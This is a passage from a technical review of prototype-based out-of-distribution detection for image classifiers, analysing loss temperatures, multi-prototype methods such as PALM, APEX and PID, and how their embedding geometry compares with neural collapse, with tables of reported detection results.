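The pull towards the correct prototype has weight $1 - p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class, and the temperature decides how soon $p_c$ approaches one. Consider an ideal result of training on 100 classes, in which the prototypes form a simplex and every embedding sits exactly on its own prototype. Each embedding then has a cosine of 1 with its own prototype and $-1/99$ with each of the others, and the compactness loss is

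$$\ell = \log\!\left(1 + 99\,e^{-\frac{100}{99\,\tau}}\right).$$

No arrangement gives a lower value, so the remaining loss comes from the temperature alone. The table lists this loss for four temperatures. The third column gives the strength of the pull, including the factor $1/\tau$, on an embedding that has drifted 20° from its prototype in a direction perpendicular to all the prototypes. The last column gives the nearest wrong prototype's share of the total push on a different embedding, which is 60° from that prototype and 90° from the other 98 wrong prototypes.

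| Temperature | Remaining loss | Pull at 20° | Share of the push from the nearest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0000002 | 0.000004 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 1.49 | 0.93 | 5% |

At $\tau = 0.05$, the loss is practically zero long before the clusters are tight. The weight of the pull drops below 1% once the drifting embedding comes within 63° of its prototype, so training barely pulls it any closer. At $\tau = 0.1$, the weight doesn't drop below 1% until the embedding is within about 25°. At $\tau = 0.2$, it never gets that low. Even an embedding exactly on its prototype has only a 61% probability of belonging to the correct class, so the pull remains strong at any distance. A higher temperature should therefore produce tighter clusters, although in the model it corresponds to a lower concentration.

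The last column shows the drawback of a higher temperature. For a photograph of a leopard whose nearest wrong prototype is tiger, most of the push at $\tau = 0.1$ moves the embedding away from tiger. At 0.3, tiger supplies 5% of the push and 98 unrelated classes supply the rest, so the loss does little to separate leopard from tiger, the one confusion that matters. Burapacheep and Li derive the same two factors, $1/\tau$ and $1 - p_c$, for the gradient with respect to the network's weights, so the fading is not an artefact of treating embeddings as freely moving points.

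### What the sweeps found

Lu and colleagues trained PALM on CIFAR-100 at four temperatures and averaged the results over the five usual test sets.

| Measure | $\tau = 0.05$ | $\tau = 0.1$ (default) | $\tau = 0.2$ | $\tau = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 (%) | 49.70 | 28.02 | 52.88 | 76.82 |
| AUROC (%) | 87.51 | 93.82 | 84.74 | 75.18 |

Moving the temperature from 0.1 to either neighbouring value raises FPR95 by more than 20 points, over five times the standard deviation between PALM's training runs (3.88 points). None of PALM's other reported settings has an effect this large. For example, raising the weight of the prototype loss from 0 to 1 changed FPR95 by about 6 points. At a temperature of 0.3, PALM's FPR95 is not far from the 83.57% obtained with the plain softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. The grid is coarse, so the best value could lie anywhere between 0.05 and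 0.2, and a finer sweep might find a broad plateau around 0.1 or a narrow dip.

Ming and colleagues also varied the temperature on CIFAR-100 and found that CIDER detects best at relatively low temperatures. This agrees with the upper half of PALM's sweep but does not show whether CIDER also deteriorates below 0.1. HyperTF, the time-series method described earlier, works well at 0.025, so PALM's drop at 0.05 does not generalize to every method.

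HyperTF's experiments are evidence against the otherwise plausible explanation that the fading pull caused PALM's result at 0.05. HyperTF's extra pull term keeps acting however confident the classifier is, so it should have helped if early fading harmed detection at low temperatures, but it barely changed the results. PALM may differ because it splits each class among six prototypes, so training has to place each image in the right part of its class as well as in the right class. Within-class and between-prototype angles at each temperature would help separate these explanations, but PALM's sweep reports only detection results.

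### Separate temperatures for images and prototypes

CIDER uses one temperature in both losses, so lowering it also makes the dispersion loss concentrate more on the closest pair of prototypes. PALM uses a temperature of 0.1 in its loss between images and prototypes, and 0.5 in its loss among the prototypes. The loss among the prototypes pulls the six prototypes of a class together and pushes the other classes' prototypes away.

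At a temperature of 0.5, that push is nearly even. PALM has 600 prototypes on CIFAR-100, so each one is pushed away from 594 prototypes of other classes. If one of those is 60° away and the rest are at right angles, the close one supplies 20% of the push at a temperature of 0.1, but less than 0.5% at 0.5. The image loss is then mostly responsible for separating confusable classes, while the prototype loss spreads all the prototypes apart.

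The higher temperature also keeps the prototype loss active throughout training. In PID, a successor to PALM that adds and removes prototypes during training, Peng and colleagues include every prototype in the denominator except the one being compared. With this denominator, the loss would still be about 2.8 at a temperature of 0.5, compared with 0.005 at 0.1, if the six prototypes of each class coincided and the classes formed a simplex. However, a higher temperature also reduces the gradient factor $1/\tau$, which is 10 for the image loss and 2 for the prototype loss. The two terms therefore have unequal influence even though Lu and colleagues give them equal weight.

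The sweep varied the temperature that defaults to 0.1, so it provides no evidence for setting the other to 0.5. PID keeps two temperatures, and so does APEX, another successor, described in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Both papers use the same hyperparameters as the methods they compare against wherever possible. Their good results show that the inherited approach still works with other numbers of prototypes, but they don't show that 0.5 is better than 0.1 or 1.

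### Learned temperatures

Gradient descent can adjust the temperature along with the network, but the compactness loss gives it a poor target. For one embedding of class $c$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\kappa = 1/\tau$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \kappa} = \sum_j p_j\,\mu_j^\top z \;-\; \mu_c^\top z.$$

The sum is the average cosine over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. When the network classifies an embedding correctly, the embedding's cosine with the correct prototype is the largest, so the derivative is negative and raising $\kappa$ lowers the loss. Once the network fits nearly all its training images, the temperature keeps falling. In the 100-class example, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce the loss from 0.49 to 0.0000002 without moving any embedding.

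*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) describes a prototype classifier designed to rely less on texture. Its temperature is learned by passing a parameter through a smooth positive function and adding a floor of 0.02. The parameter starts at 1, so the initial temperature is about 1.33. The floor is the usual safeguard against division by zero, but it also limits how sharp the softmax can become. Because the temperature is learned, the pull toward the prototypes can change during training from one that never fades to one that fades almost at once, without a preset schedule. The final classification uses the unscaled similarities, so the temperature is used only in training.

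This work does not concern OOD detection. Among the detection methods described earlier, CASE and SIREN learn their temperatures, and SIREN's learned temperature did little better than the best fixed value. Training adjusts a learned temperature to reduce the training loss, but the PALM sweep suggests that the temperature with the lowest training loss can be far from the one that gives the best detection.

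### Choosing a temperature without OOD data

Lu and colleagues report their temperature sweep on the same OOD sets they use for their main results, so it cannot show whether someone without those images would have picked 0.1. The simplest alternative is to choose the temperature by accuracy on held-out ID images. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) did this for a prototype loss in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, without using the OOD test sets to make the choice. Their $\tau$ multiplies the squared distance to a prototype, so a larger value sharpens the softmax. For unit vectors, it would correspond to a cosine temperature of $1/(2\tau)$. But their embeddings can have any length, so the network can partly offset a poor choice of $\tau$ by stretching or shrinking them. This isn't possible when embeddings are fixed to the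 unit sphere, so the choice matters more there.

Accuracy is also a weak guide to detection. CIDER's dispersion loss, for example, hardly changed accuracy but greatly improved detection on LSUN. Genç and colleagues found comparable accuracy for three of their four losses, but ordinary cross-entropy gave the most consistent detection. Ming and colleagues note that earlier work also favours a fairly small temperature for classification. Accuracy should therefore at least be enough to rule out values as high as 0.3, though it may not distinguish 0.05 from 0.1.

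Burapacheep and Li instead made artificial outliers by adding speckle noise to ID images. They used these to choose the temperature in INK's score, which can differ from the training temperature. They picked 0.05, which gave the highest AUROC, although the network was trained at 0.1. On real far-OOD images with CIFAR-100 as ID, the best test-time temperature roughly matched the training one, so the noisy images gave a usable but inexact value. Noise is an odd substitute for real outliers, though, because a noisy ID image still belongs to a known class. Tuning a detector to reject such images may do little to help it reject unknown classes.

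One could use the remaining-loss formula to choose a temperature without outliers, by picking the value that leaves the same loss at the ideal arrangement, 0.004, as 0.1 does for 100 classes. This gives about 0.14 for ten classes and 0.08 for a thousand, provided the sphere has enough dimensions for the simplex. The temperature depends only logarithmically on the number of classes, which may be why researchers can reuse 0.1 across datasets. But the rule starts from a value that worked on CIFAR-100, and HyperTF's 0.025 does not fit it.

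Holding out some of the known classes would imitate near-OOD inputs more closely. One could train on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes at several temperatures, treat the other 20 as unfamiliar, and retrain on all 100 with the best temperature. Four temperatures would take roughly 11 hours on one graphics card at the speed Lu and colleagues report for PALM, about 20 seconds per epoch for 500 epochs.

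## Several prototypes for one class

CIDER represents each class by a single prototype, no matter how much its images vary. PALM gives each class six, so photographs of a bus from the front and from the side can cluster around different prototypes. Lu and colleagues found that PALM detects unfamiliar inputs better with several prototypes per class than with one. It is less clear how many a class needs, or whether the number should differ between classes. APEX, which chooses a number for each class, did almost as well when those numbers were randomly shuffled among the classes. PID, which adds and deletes prototypes during training, ended with only 168 prototypes for 100 classes.

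### A varied class around one point

Suppose front views of buses lie 30° to the left of the bus prototype on a circle and side views lie 30° to the right, each group spreading 10° either way. A detector that accepts everything within a fixed angle of the prototype must accept an 80° arc to keep both groups, including the empty middle, where a lorry might fall. Two prototypes, one for each group, would need only two arcs of 20°.

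The objection would disappear if the network could move both groups onto the prototype, as the compactness loss encourages. In practice, some CIFAR-100 images end up almost at a right angle to their nearest CIDER prototype. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that one prototype can't represent a varied class. They show that images lie closer to their nearest prototype under PALM than under CIDER, and that far fewer have a cosine similarity below 0.8 with it. Part of that difference would be expected even if the class formed a single round cluster, because the nearest of PALM's six prototypes is usually closer than a single prototype would be.

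Neither the KNN score nor PALM's default, the Mahalanobis score, uses the prototypes at test time, so extra prototypes can improve detection only by changing the features the network learns.

### The mixture in PALM

PALM models class $c$ as a mixture of $K = 6$ vMF clouds with the same concentration $\kappa$. For image $i$ with embedding $z_i$, the density is

$$p(z_i \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}^c\, Z_d(\kappa)\exp(\kappa\, p_k^{c\top} z_i),$$

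where $p_k^c$ is the $k$-th prototype of the class and $w_{ik}^c$ is the weight that links image $i$ to it.

In an ordinary mixture, each cloud has one weight that applies to every input, such as 30% for front views of buses. PALM's weights differ from image to image and favour the closest prototypes, so the formula is not a true density. If all of each image's weight went to its nearest prototype and the six clouds barely overlapped, the total over the sphere would be about six instead of one. This doesn't matter in PALM, which uses the formula only for training, but it would be a problem for a method that scores inputs by density, as INK does.

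### Sharing out the images

PALM has to decide the weights during training, since no label distinguishes front views from side views. If each image simply went to its nearest prototype, one prototype could collect the whole class and leave the other five unused. PALM prevents this with a method from SwAV, a 2020 algorithm for learning from unlabelled images. For the images of one class in a batch, it chooses the weights that maximise

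$$\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, p_k^\top z_i + \epsilon H(W),$$

where $H(W)$ is the entropy of the weights. Every image must give out the same total weight, and every prototype must receive the same total. The entropy term rewards spreading an image over several prototypes, and $\epsilon$ controls how much. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.05.

The solution starts from $\exp(p_k^\top z_i/\epsilon)$ for each prototype-image pair. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm then alternates between rescaling these numbers so that the prototypes have equal totals and rescaling them so that the images do. PALM does three rounds of this.

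The table shows an example with four images and two prototypes. Each image's weights sum to 1, so each prototype should receive a total of 2. The last three columns show the weight on prototype 1, and the rest goes to prototype 2.

| Image | Cosine with prototype 1 | Cosine with prototype 2 | Before balancing | After three rounds | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
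| B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 2.48 | 2.07 | 2.00 |

Before balancing, prototype 1 has more than its share of the weight. The first round multiplies its weights by 2/2.48 and those of prototype 2 by 2/1.52, then rescales each image's weights so that they sum to 1 again. Balancing mostly changes the weights of images that are about equally close to both prototypes. Image C is equally close to both, yet ends up with 73% of its weight on prototype 2, while image A's weights barely change.

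Equal totals make sense for a large and varied sample, but a CIFAR-100 class has only about ten embeddings in a batch to share among six prototypes. They come from two altered versions of each of about five photographs. If a batch contained only images A and B, the balancing would still send half of the total weight to prototype 2. It would assign 73% of image B's weight there, although B is clearly closer to prototype 1. A batch that happens to contain only side views of buses therefore also moves the front-view prototypes towards side views. SwAV can enlarge the sample with a queue of embeddings from earlier batches, and the SwAV loss in MMPretrain, an open-source image classification library, supports one. PALM's published algorithm uses only the current batch, but its slow prototype updates average out some of the error.

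The calculation is fast, at 32 milliseconds per Sinkhorn step. Lu and colleagues report that storing six prototypes per class instead of one increases the number of parameters by 1.2%.

### Pruning the weights

PALM next keeps the five largest of each image's six weights and sets the smallest to zero, to stop the image from influencing a prototype that mainly represents a different part of the class. The published formula keeps only weights strictly greater than the fifth largest, which would leave four, but the accompanying text says five.

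Dropping the smallest of six weights usually changes little. Suppose an image's cosines with the six prototypes are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. Ignoring the balancing, the closest prototype gets 63% of the weight and the farthest gets 0.4%. Lu and colleagues report that detection improved as they kept more weights, up to five. Heavy pruning therefore hurts, but the evidence that light pruning helps is much weaker.

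### The likelihood loss

PALM's main loss replaces the single exponential in CIDER's compactness loss with a weighted sum over the prototypes of a class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\sum_k w_{ik}^{c(i)} \exp(p_k^{c(i)\top} z_i/\tau)}{\sum_c \sum_k w_{ik}^{c} \exp(p_k^{c\top} z_i/\tau)}.$$

The loss pulls an image towards each prototype of its class in proportion to that prototype's term in the numerator. Each term depends on the similarity $p_k^\top z_i$ through both the weight, with $\epsilon = 0.05$, and the exponential, with $\tau = 0.1$. Apart from the balancing factors, the term is $\exp(30\, p_k^\top z_i)$, equivalent to a single temperature of about 0.033. After three rounds, image B has 76% of its weight on prototype 1, but that prototype supplies 90% of the pull, so the "soft" assignment is fairly hard in practice.

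PALM computes weights only between an image and the prototypes of its own class, but the denominator also contains $w_{ik}^c$ for all the other classes. These weights can't be zero, because the fraction would then equal 1 for every image and the network would learn nothing. Most likely, each prototype of another class has a weight of 1, since the loss for PALM's version without labels has an unweighted denominator.

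That choice would make the loss stricter than CIDER's. For an embedding equally close to all 600 prototypes, the correct class would have a probability of 1/595 instead of 1/100, because its weights sum to 1 while every other class contributes six full terms. The embedding's cosine with the correct class's prototypes would have to be about 0.18 higher to bring this probability back to 1/100. Making the weights of every class sum to 1 would remove this extra margin. APEX and PID repeat the formula with the same gap.

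### Why the six prototypes do not merge

The likelihood loss does not act on pairs of prototypes, so PALM adds a prototype contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k}\log\frac{\sum_{k'\neq k}\exp(p_k^{c\top}p_{k'}^{c}/\tau_p)}{\sum_{\text{others}}\exp(p_k^{c\top}p_{k'}^{c'}/\tau_p)}.$$

The numerator measures how close a prototype is to the other five of its class, and the denominator measures how close it is to a wider set of prototypes. APEX includes only prototypes of other classes in that set, while PID includes every prototype except the one under comparison. In both versions, the loss falls when prototypes of the same class move together. It is lowest when the six prototypes of each class coincide and the classes are as far apart as possible.

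The likelihood loss does not favor spreading out a class's prototypes, because its numerator is also largest when an image and all its prototypes are at one point. PALM's complete objective is therefore lowest when each class is at a single point, which is the arrangement CIDER aims for, although PALM introduced several prototypes to avoid forcing a class onto one point.

The prototypes can stay apart because neither loss moves them directly. They are slowly updated moving averages that start in random directions, so early in training the image embeddings of a class move towards six distant and nearly fixed targets. Some of the sub-clusters may therefore result more from the random start than from real differences such as front and side views.

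Equal sharing helps keep prototypes separate, but it can't separate prototypes that have already merged. If two prototypes coincide exactly, every image is equally close to both, so they receive the same weights and updates.

A small gap between two prototypes of the same class grows if $\sigma^2$, the variance of the class's embeddings in the direction of the gap, exceeds $\epsilon$, which is 0.05, and shrinks otherwise. This is because the weights favour images on each prototype's own side, so the two weighted averages differ by about $\sigma^2/\epsilon$ times the original gap. Two tight groups of images reach a variance of 0.05 when they are about 26° apart. If a class varied less than this, its prototypes would drift together unless something else held them apart.

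CIDER's embeddings on CIFAR-10 have a total variance of about 0.13 around the class mean, summed over all directions. A single direction would need to account for more than a third of that variance to pass the threshold. Many classes may not have such a dominant direction, so PALM may end up with fewer than six distinct prototypes for them. Measuring the angles between prototypes of the same class after training would test this directly, but Lu and colleagues do not report those angles.

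### What PALM's ablations establish

At its default weight of 1, the contrastive loss lowers PALM's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 5.75 points and raises AUROC by 1.40 points, though the improvement in FPR95 may be partly chance. When Lu and colleagues tried smaller weights, FPR95 was 33.04% at 0.1, little better than without the loss, and 27.65% at 0.5, about the same as at the default.

The gain from a contrastive loss that pulls a class's prototypes together is not evidence that having several prototypes helps, because the loss tends to make them less distinct. The gain may come mainly from pushing different classes apart, which CIDER's dispersion loss also does.

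Detection improved as the number of prototypes per class rose, but the worst result, with one prototype, is hard to interpret. With one prototype per class, the numerator of the contrastive loss is an empty sum, so its logarithm is undefined. The one-prototype model must have used a different loss or dropped the term, and its worse result may reflect that change as well as the number of prototypes.

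Soft assignment also outperformed hard assignment, in which each image belongs to a single prototype. Lu and colleagues explain that soft weights keep training from getting stuck in a poor arrangement. This is plausible at the start of training, when the six prototypes are random and the nearest one is not a meaningful match. Later the difference should be small, because the pull under soft assignment already concentrates on the closest prototype.

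### Training without labels

PALM uses labels only to decide which prototypes an image may use. The unlabelled version keeps one pool of prototypes for the whole dataset and divides all the images equally among them. It makes two altered versions of each image and trains the network to predict the assignment of one from the embedding of the other. Equal division matters more here, because without it the network could satisfy the loss by assigning every image to the same prototype.

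Without labels, PALM had an average FPR95 of 43.37% and an AUROC of 88.07% on CIFAR-100. CSI, an earlier method that combines several image transformations and needs about four times the computation, had 53.55% and 86.11%. In the same experiments, Lu and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 40.85% for CIDER, which uses labels and one prototype per class, so PALM came close to it without labels. With labels, PALM's FPR95 fell to 28.02%.

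### Collisions between classes, and APEX

Extra prototypes can end up too close to those of other classes. For APEX, Peng and colleagues trained PALM on CIFAR-100 and looked for prototypes of different classes with a cosine above 0.99, or within about 8° of each other. They found 55 such prototypes, 9.17% of the 600. The collisions mostly involved similar classes, such as leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, or bus and train.

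Peng and colleagues blame the fixed number of six prototypes per class. They argue that an apple needs fewer prototypes than a pride of lions, so six is more than a simple class needs. The equal-sharing rule could then produce collisions, because it gives every leopard prototype a sixth of the leopard images in each batch, and an unneeded prototype may collect the leopards that most resemble tigers.

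APEX sets the number for each class before training. It passes the training images through DINOv2, a large network that Meta trained on unlabelled photographs, and fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of clouds to the features of each class. It then picks the number $k$ with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\text{BIC}(k) = N_k \ln n_c - 2\ln \hat L_c(k),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images in the class, $N_k$ is the number of parameters in the mixture and $\hat L_c(k)$ is the highest likelihood it achieves. More clouds always fit at least as well, so the first term charges for the extra parameters.

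The penalty for each added Gaussian depends heavily on its covariance matrix. DINOv2's smallest version outputs 384 numbers per image. In that many dimensions, a Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix has about 74,000 parameters, while one with a separate variance for each dimension has 769. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so this choice could change the number of Gaussians selected for most classes.

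Peng and colleagues tested whether the numbers of prototypes chosen by BIC mattered by comparing them with random numbers per class and with the BIC numbers shuffled to the wrong classes. The last column gives the largest cosine between prototypes of different classes, converted to an angle.

| Prototypes per class | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Colliding prototypes | Closest pair from different classes |
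|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six for every class | 33.41 | 92.47 | 55 | under 2° |
| Random | 32.74 | 91.79 | 25 | 5.7° |
| BIC numbers, shuffled | 30.81 | 92.41 | 18 | 7.3° |
| BIC numbers | 30.10 | 92.60 | 0 | 9.2° |

Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the right number of prototypes need not go to the right class, although they describe the shuffled result as a failure that proves it must. Shuffled numbers achieve 2.60 of the 3.31 points of improvement in FPR95, and the correct allocation adds only 0.71. This difference could easily be chance, because the standard deviation between runs of the BIC version is 1.29 points. The same applies to the 0.19-point difference in AUROC.

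The claim that APEX eliminates collisions depends on the threshold. Its closest pair of prototypes from different classes is 9.2° apart, and a pair counts as a collision within 8°. In the table, FPR95 falls steadily as collisions decrease, but AUROC does not rise steadily. Giving each class a random number of prototypes produces fewer than half as many collisions as giving every class six, but a lower AUROC.

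The BIC version's printed average FPR95 of 30.10% also doesn't match its five test-set values of 3.41%, 64.72%, 9.91%, 28.79% and 33.67%, which average 28.10%. Each value is within 0.12 points of the one Lu and colleagues published for PALM with six prototypes per class. If 28.10% and the shuffled figure are both correct, the right allocation improves FPR95 by 2.7 points, which may be a real effect. But APEX's prototypes would then do no better than the original PALM, whose published average is 28.02%.

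APEX also changes the detection score. It rates each prototype by its average cosine with its own images plus its distance from the nearest prototype of another class. It combines the ratings of a class into a confidence and divides the Mahalanobis distance to that class by one plus half the confidence. An input therefore counts as closer to a class with highly rated prototypes. The confidence also rises with the number of prototypes, so the detector accepts inputs more readily for classes that have more of them.

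The new score lowered FPR95 from 30.10% to 29.32%, a change smaller than the variation between runs. It lowered the FPR95 of CIDER, which has one prototype per class, from 46.97% to 43.36%, so the score's benefit does not depend on having several prototypes.

### Splitting and deleting prototypes in PID

PID adjusts the number of prototypes while the network trains. Between epochs 200 and 250 it splits prototypes whose images are too spread out, and between epochs 250 and 300 it deletes those it rates as unhelpful. It waits five epochs after any change. In the run that Peng and colleagues plot, the number of prototypes rose to 726, then fell to 168.

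The splitting rule computes the variance $v_k$ of the images assigned to each prototype. If $v_k$ stays above $\lambda$ times the average variance of the prototypes in its class, PID replaces the prototype with two, placed along the direction in which its images vary most. The default $\lambda$ is 2, so in a class with six prototypes, a prototype is split only if its variance stays above 2.5 times the average of the other five.

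This rule compares the variances of a class's prototypes only with each other, so it does not measure how complex the class is. If all six lion prototypes have equally large variances, none exceeds twice the average and the class gains no prototypes, however varied lions are. A class with two prototypes can never split at $\lambda = 2$, because neither variance can exceed the sum of both.

PID deletes a prototype if its boundary score is below 2.5. The score is the distance to the nearest prototype of another class divided by the distance to the nearest one of the same class, where distance is one minus the cosine. Suppose the nearest prototype of another class is 80° away, a distance of 0.83. If the nearest one of the same class is 20° away, a distance of 0.06, the score is about 14 and PID keeps the prototype. If the nearest one of the same class is 60° away, a distance of 0.5, the score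 is 1.7 and PID deletes the prototype.

Peng and colleagues' deletion rule keeps near-duplicates, although they present it as a way to remove redundancy. It tends to remove prototypes far from the rest of their class, which are most likely to represent an unusual group of images. Removing them might still help if they lie close to other classes, as the colliding prototypes in PALM do.

The deletions are also indirect evidence that many prototypes of the same class were well apart by epoch 250. PID deleted more than 500 prototypes, but it would have deleted few if the six prototypes of each class had nearly coincided, because their scores would have been very high.

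If each of the 100 classes keeps at least one of the 168 prototypes, at least 32 classes have only one. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that PALM works worst with one prototype per class, unless extra prototypes help mainly in the first half of training or only for some classes.

PID's average FPR95 at the default settings is 25.27%, with a standard deviation of 1.43 points. The next table shows the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100, in per cent, when Peng and colleagues changed one threshold at a time.

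| Threshold varied | 0.2 lower | 0.1 lower | Default | 0.1 higher | 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting (default 2.0) | 33.44 | 36.70 | 25.27 | 38.56 | 42.17 |
| Deletion (default 2.5) | 29.23 | 31.12 | 25.27 | 32.85 | 28.98 |

Changing the splitting threshold by 0.1 in either direction raises FPR95 by more than 11 points. In a class with six prototypes, this only changes the variance needed for a split from 2.5 times the average of the other prototypes to about 2.3 or 2.7 times. Nothing in the mechanism suggests that such a small change should matter so much. At every other setting tested, PID does no better than the 33.41% that Peng and colleagues measured for PALM.

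The paper describes the deletion threshold as robust, but the results don't vary smoothly with it. The default is best, the values next to it are worse, and the values farther out are better again. This suggests that large random variation contributes to the results and that the defaults benefited from selection on the test sets.

The ablation of the two rules also overstates what they add to PALM. FPR95 was 34.42% with splitting alone, 41.20% with deletion alone and 43.04% with neither. Without either rule, PID should be nearly identical to PALM, yet its FPR95 is almost 10 points worse than the PALM result reported in the same paper. Only the complete method at its default settings clearly improves on that result.

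### Coarse, fine and continuous prototypes

Yulong Jia and colleagues proposed diversified multi-prototype learning (DMPL) in 2025. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the method combines coarse prototypes with fine ones for parts of a class and tries to open gaps between the sub-clusters, where OOD inputs could stand out. This extends CIDER's idea of gaps between classes to gaps within a class, which PALM's contrastive loss tends to close. In the PID experiments, DMPL had an average FPR95 of 35.93% on CIFAR-100, slightly worse than PALM's 33.41%. The difference varied by dataset, with DMPL 9 points better than PALM on Textures and 14 points worse on SVHN.

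In *Distributional Prototype Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (KDD 2025), Bo Peng and colleagues avoid choosing how many prototypes to use by modeling the prototypes of a class as a continuous distribution, in effect infinitely many of them. They use Gaussians so that the loss has an exact formula and training steps don't have to approximate an average over random draws.

The exact formula is possible because the average of an exponential over a Gaussian is itself an exponential. If the prototype $\mu$ follows a Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, then

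$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\mu^\top z/\tau)\big] = \exp\!\left(\frac{m^\top z}{\tau} + \frac{z^\top S z}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The first part is the usual cosine term, with $m$ as the prototype. The second raises the score of an embedding that differs from the mean in a direction where the prototypes vary. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.1, $m$ has length one and the prototypes have a variance of 0.05 in one direction. For an embedding 20° from the mean in that direction, the first part lowers the score by 0.60 and the second raises it by 0.29. If the embedding is 20° away in any other direction, the second part adds nothing.

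A class can therefore be wider in some directions than in others, which CIDER's round clouds do not allow. A single Gaussian still has only one peak, so it suits a class that varies continuously, like buses seen from every angle, better than one that divides into separate groups.

### Classes of unequal size

Everything above assumes that classes have similar numbers of images. In medical collections, a few conditions are common and most are rare. If a hundred classes had frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a batch of 512 images would contain about 99 from the most common class and one from the rarest.

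PALM's equal sharing fails for the rare class. If a batch contains only one embedding of a class, each of the six prototypes must receive a weight of one sixth, however close or far the prototype is from the embedding. Over many batches, this moves all six prototypes towards the same average, leaving the class with six copies of one prototype.

MARVEL addresses unequal class frequencies with several classifiers instead of several prototypes per class. Anudeep and Sundaresan train three classifiers, which they call experts, under different assumptions about class frequencies. One favours common classes, one treats all classes equally and one favours rare classes. A fourth learns to separate known images from auxiliary outliers. Anudeep and Sundaresan argue that the features of rare classes are sparse and drift towards those of common classes, so detectors mistake rare conditions for unfamiliar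 ones.

The BIC rule in APEX would give a rare class fewer prototypes, because the likelihood gain from an extra cluster grows roughly in proportion to the number of images, while the penalty for its parameters grows only with the logarithm of that number. The CIFAR-100 experiments can't test whether this helps, because every class has 500 training images.

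## How the geometry compares with a neural-collapse simplex

Ordinary classifiers trained for long enough reach an arrangement called neural collapse, in which each class shrinks to a point and the points spread out as evenly as possible. CIDER's two losses are lowest at the same arrangement, but its trained embeddings do not fully reach it. On CIFAR-10 test images, CIDER's prototypes are 87.5° apart on average, compared with 96.4° in the ideal arrangement, and the clusters around them have a typical radius of 21°. Experiments give conflicting results on whether collapsing further would improve detection. Moderate collapse often goes with better detection, but networks trained to collapse strongly begin to place unfamiliar inputs inside the clusters of known classes.

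### Neural collapse and the simplex

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven image datasets and kept the most accurate network for each combination of dataset and architecture. They continued training after the networks made practically no errors on the training images, because the loss keeps falling even then. During this late phase, four things happened in the penultimate features:

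- The features of each class shrank towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the global mean (the average of all training features), approached equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as wide as equal angles can be.
- The weight vectors of the final layer lined up with the class means.
- The network's decision came to match the class with the nearest mean.

The class means form a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. This is a set of $C$ vectors of equal length in which every pair has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. Two class means point in opposite directions, and three are 120° apart. The ideal angle is 96.4° for 10 classes and 90.6° for 100, and it approaches 90° as the number of classes grows.

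Papyan and colleagues build the simplex from $C$ perpendicular unit vectors by subtracting their average from each and rescaling the results to length one. With three classes, the vector (1, 0, 0) minus the average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The other two vectors give the same numbers in a different order, and each pair has a cosine of −1/2.

CIDER nearly satisfies the last two properties by construction, because its prototypes replace the final layer's weight vectors and follow the class means, and its softmax gives the nearest prototype the highest probability. The comparison therefore depends mainly on how far the clusters shrink and how the prototypes spread.

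### Why the dispersion loss is lowest at a simplex

The dispersion loss averages, over classes, the logarithm of the mean exponentiated cosine between one prototype and the others. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. Applying it to each class gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{C(C-1)\,\tau}\sum_{i\neq j}\mu_i^\top\mu_j .$$

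The sum on the right has a lower limit, because the squared length of any vector is at least zero:

$$0 \;\le\; \Big\|\sum_i \mu_i\Big\|^2 = C + \sum_{i\neq j}\mu_i^\top\mu_j .$$

The sum over pairs is therefore at least $-C$, and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} \;\ge\; -\frac{1}{(C-1)\,\tau}.$$

The loss reaches this limit only if both inequalities are exact. Jensen's inequality is exact only when each prototype has the same cosine with all the others. Cosine is symmetric, so every pair must then have the same cosine $a$. The second inequality is exact only when the prototypes sum to zero. This requires $C + C(C-1)a = 0$, so $a = -1/(C-1)$. The minimum is therefore always a simplex.

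The simplex exists on the sphere only if $C$ is at most $d+1$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, because its $C$ vectors span $C-1$ dimensions. At CIDER's temperature of 0.1, the lowest possible dispersion loss is −1.11 for 10 classes and −0.10 for 100 classes.

The compactness loss is also lowest at a simplex, with every embedding on its class's prototype, if the classes have equal sizes and the embeddings can move freely. CIDER and neural collapse therefore share an ideal arrangement, although CIDER's simplex is centred on the origin.

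### The angles that training reaches

Ming and colleagues measured embeddings of the CIFAR-10 test set from models trained with three different losses. They averaged the cosines, then converted the averages to degrees. Separability is how much farther OOD embeddings lie from their nearest prototype than ID embeddings do, averaged over CIFAR-100, LSUN, iSUN, Textures and SVHN. The last row of the table gives the values at full collapse with 10 classes.

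| Training loss | Between prototypes | Within class | ID–OOD separability |
|---|---|---|---|
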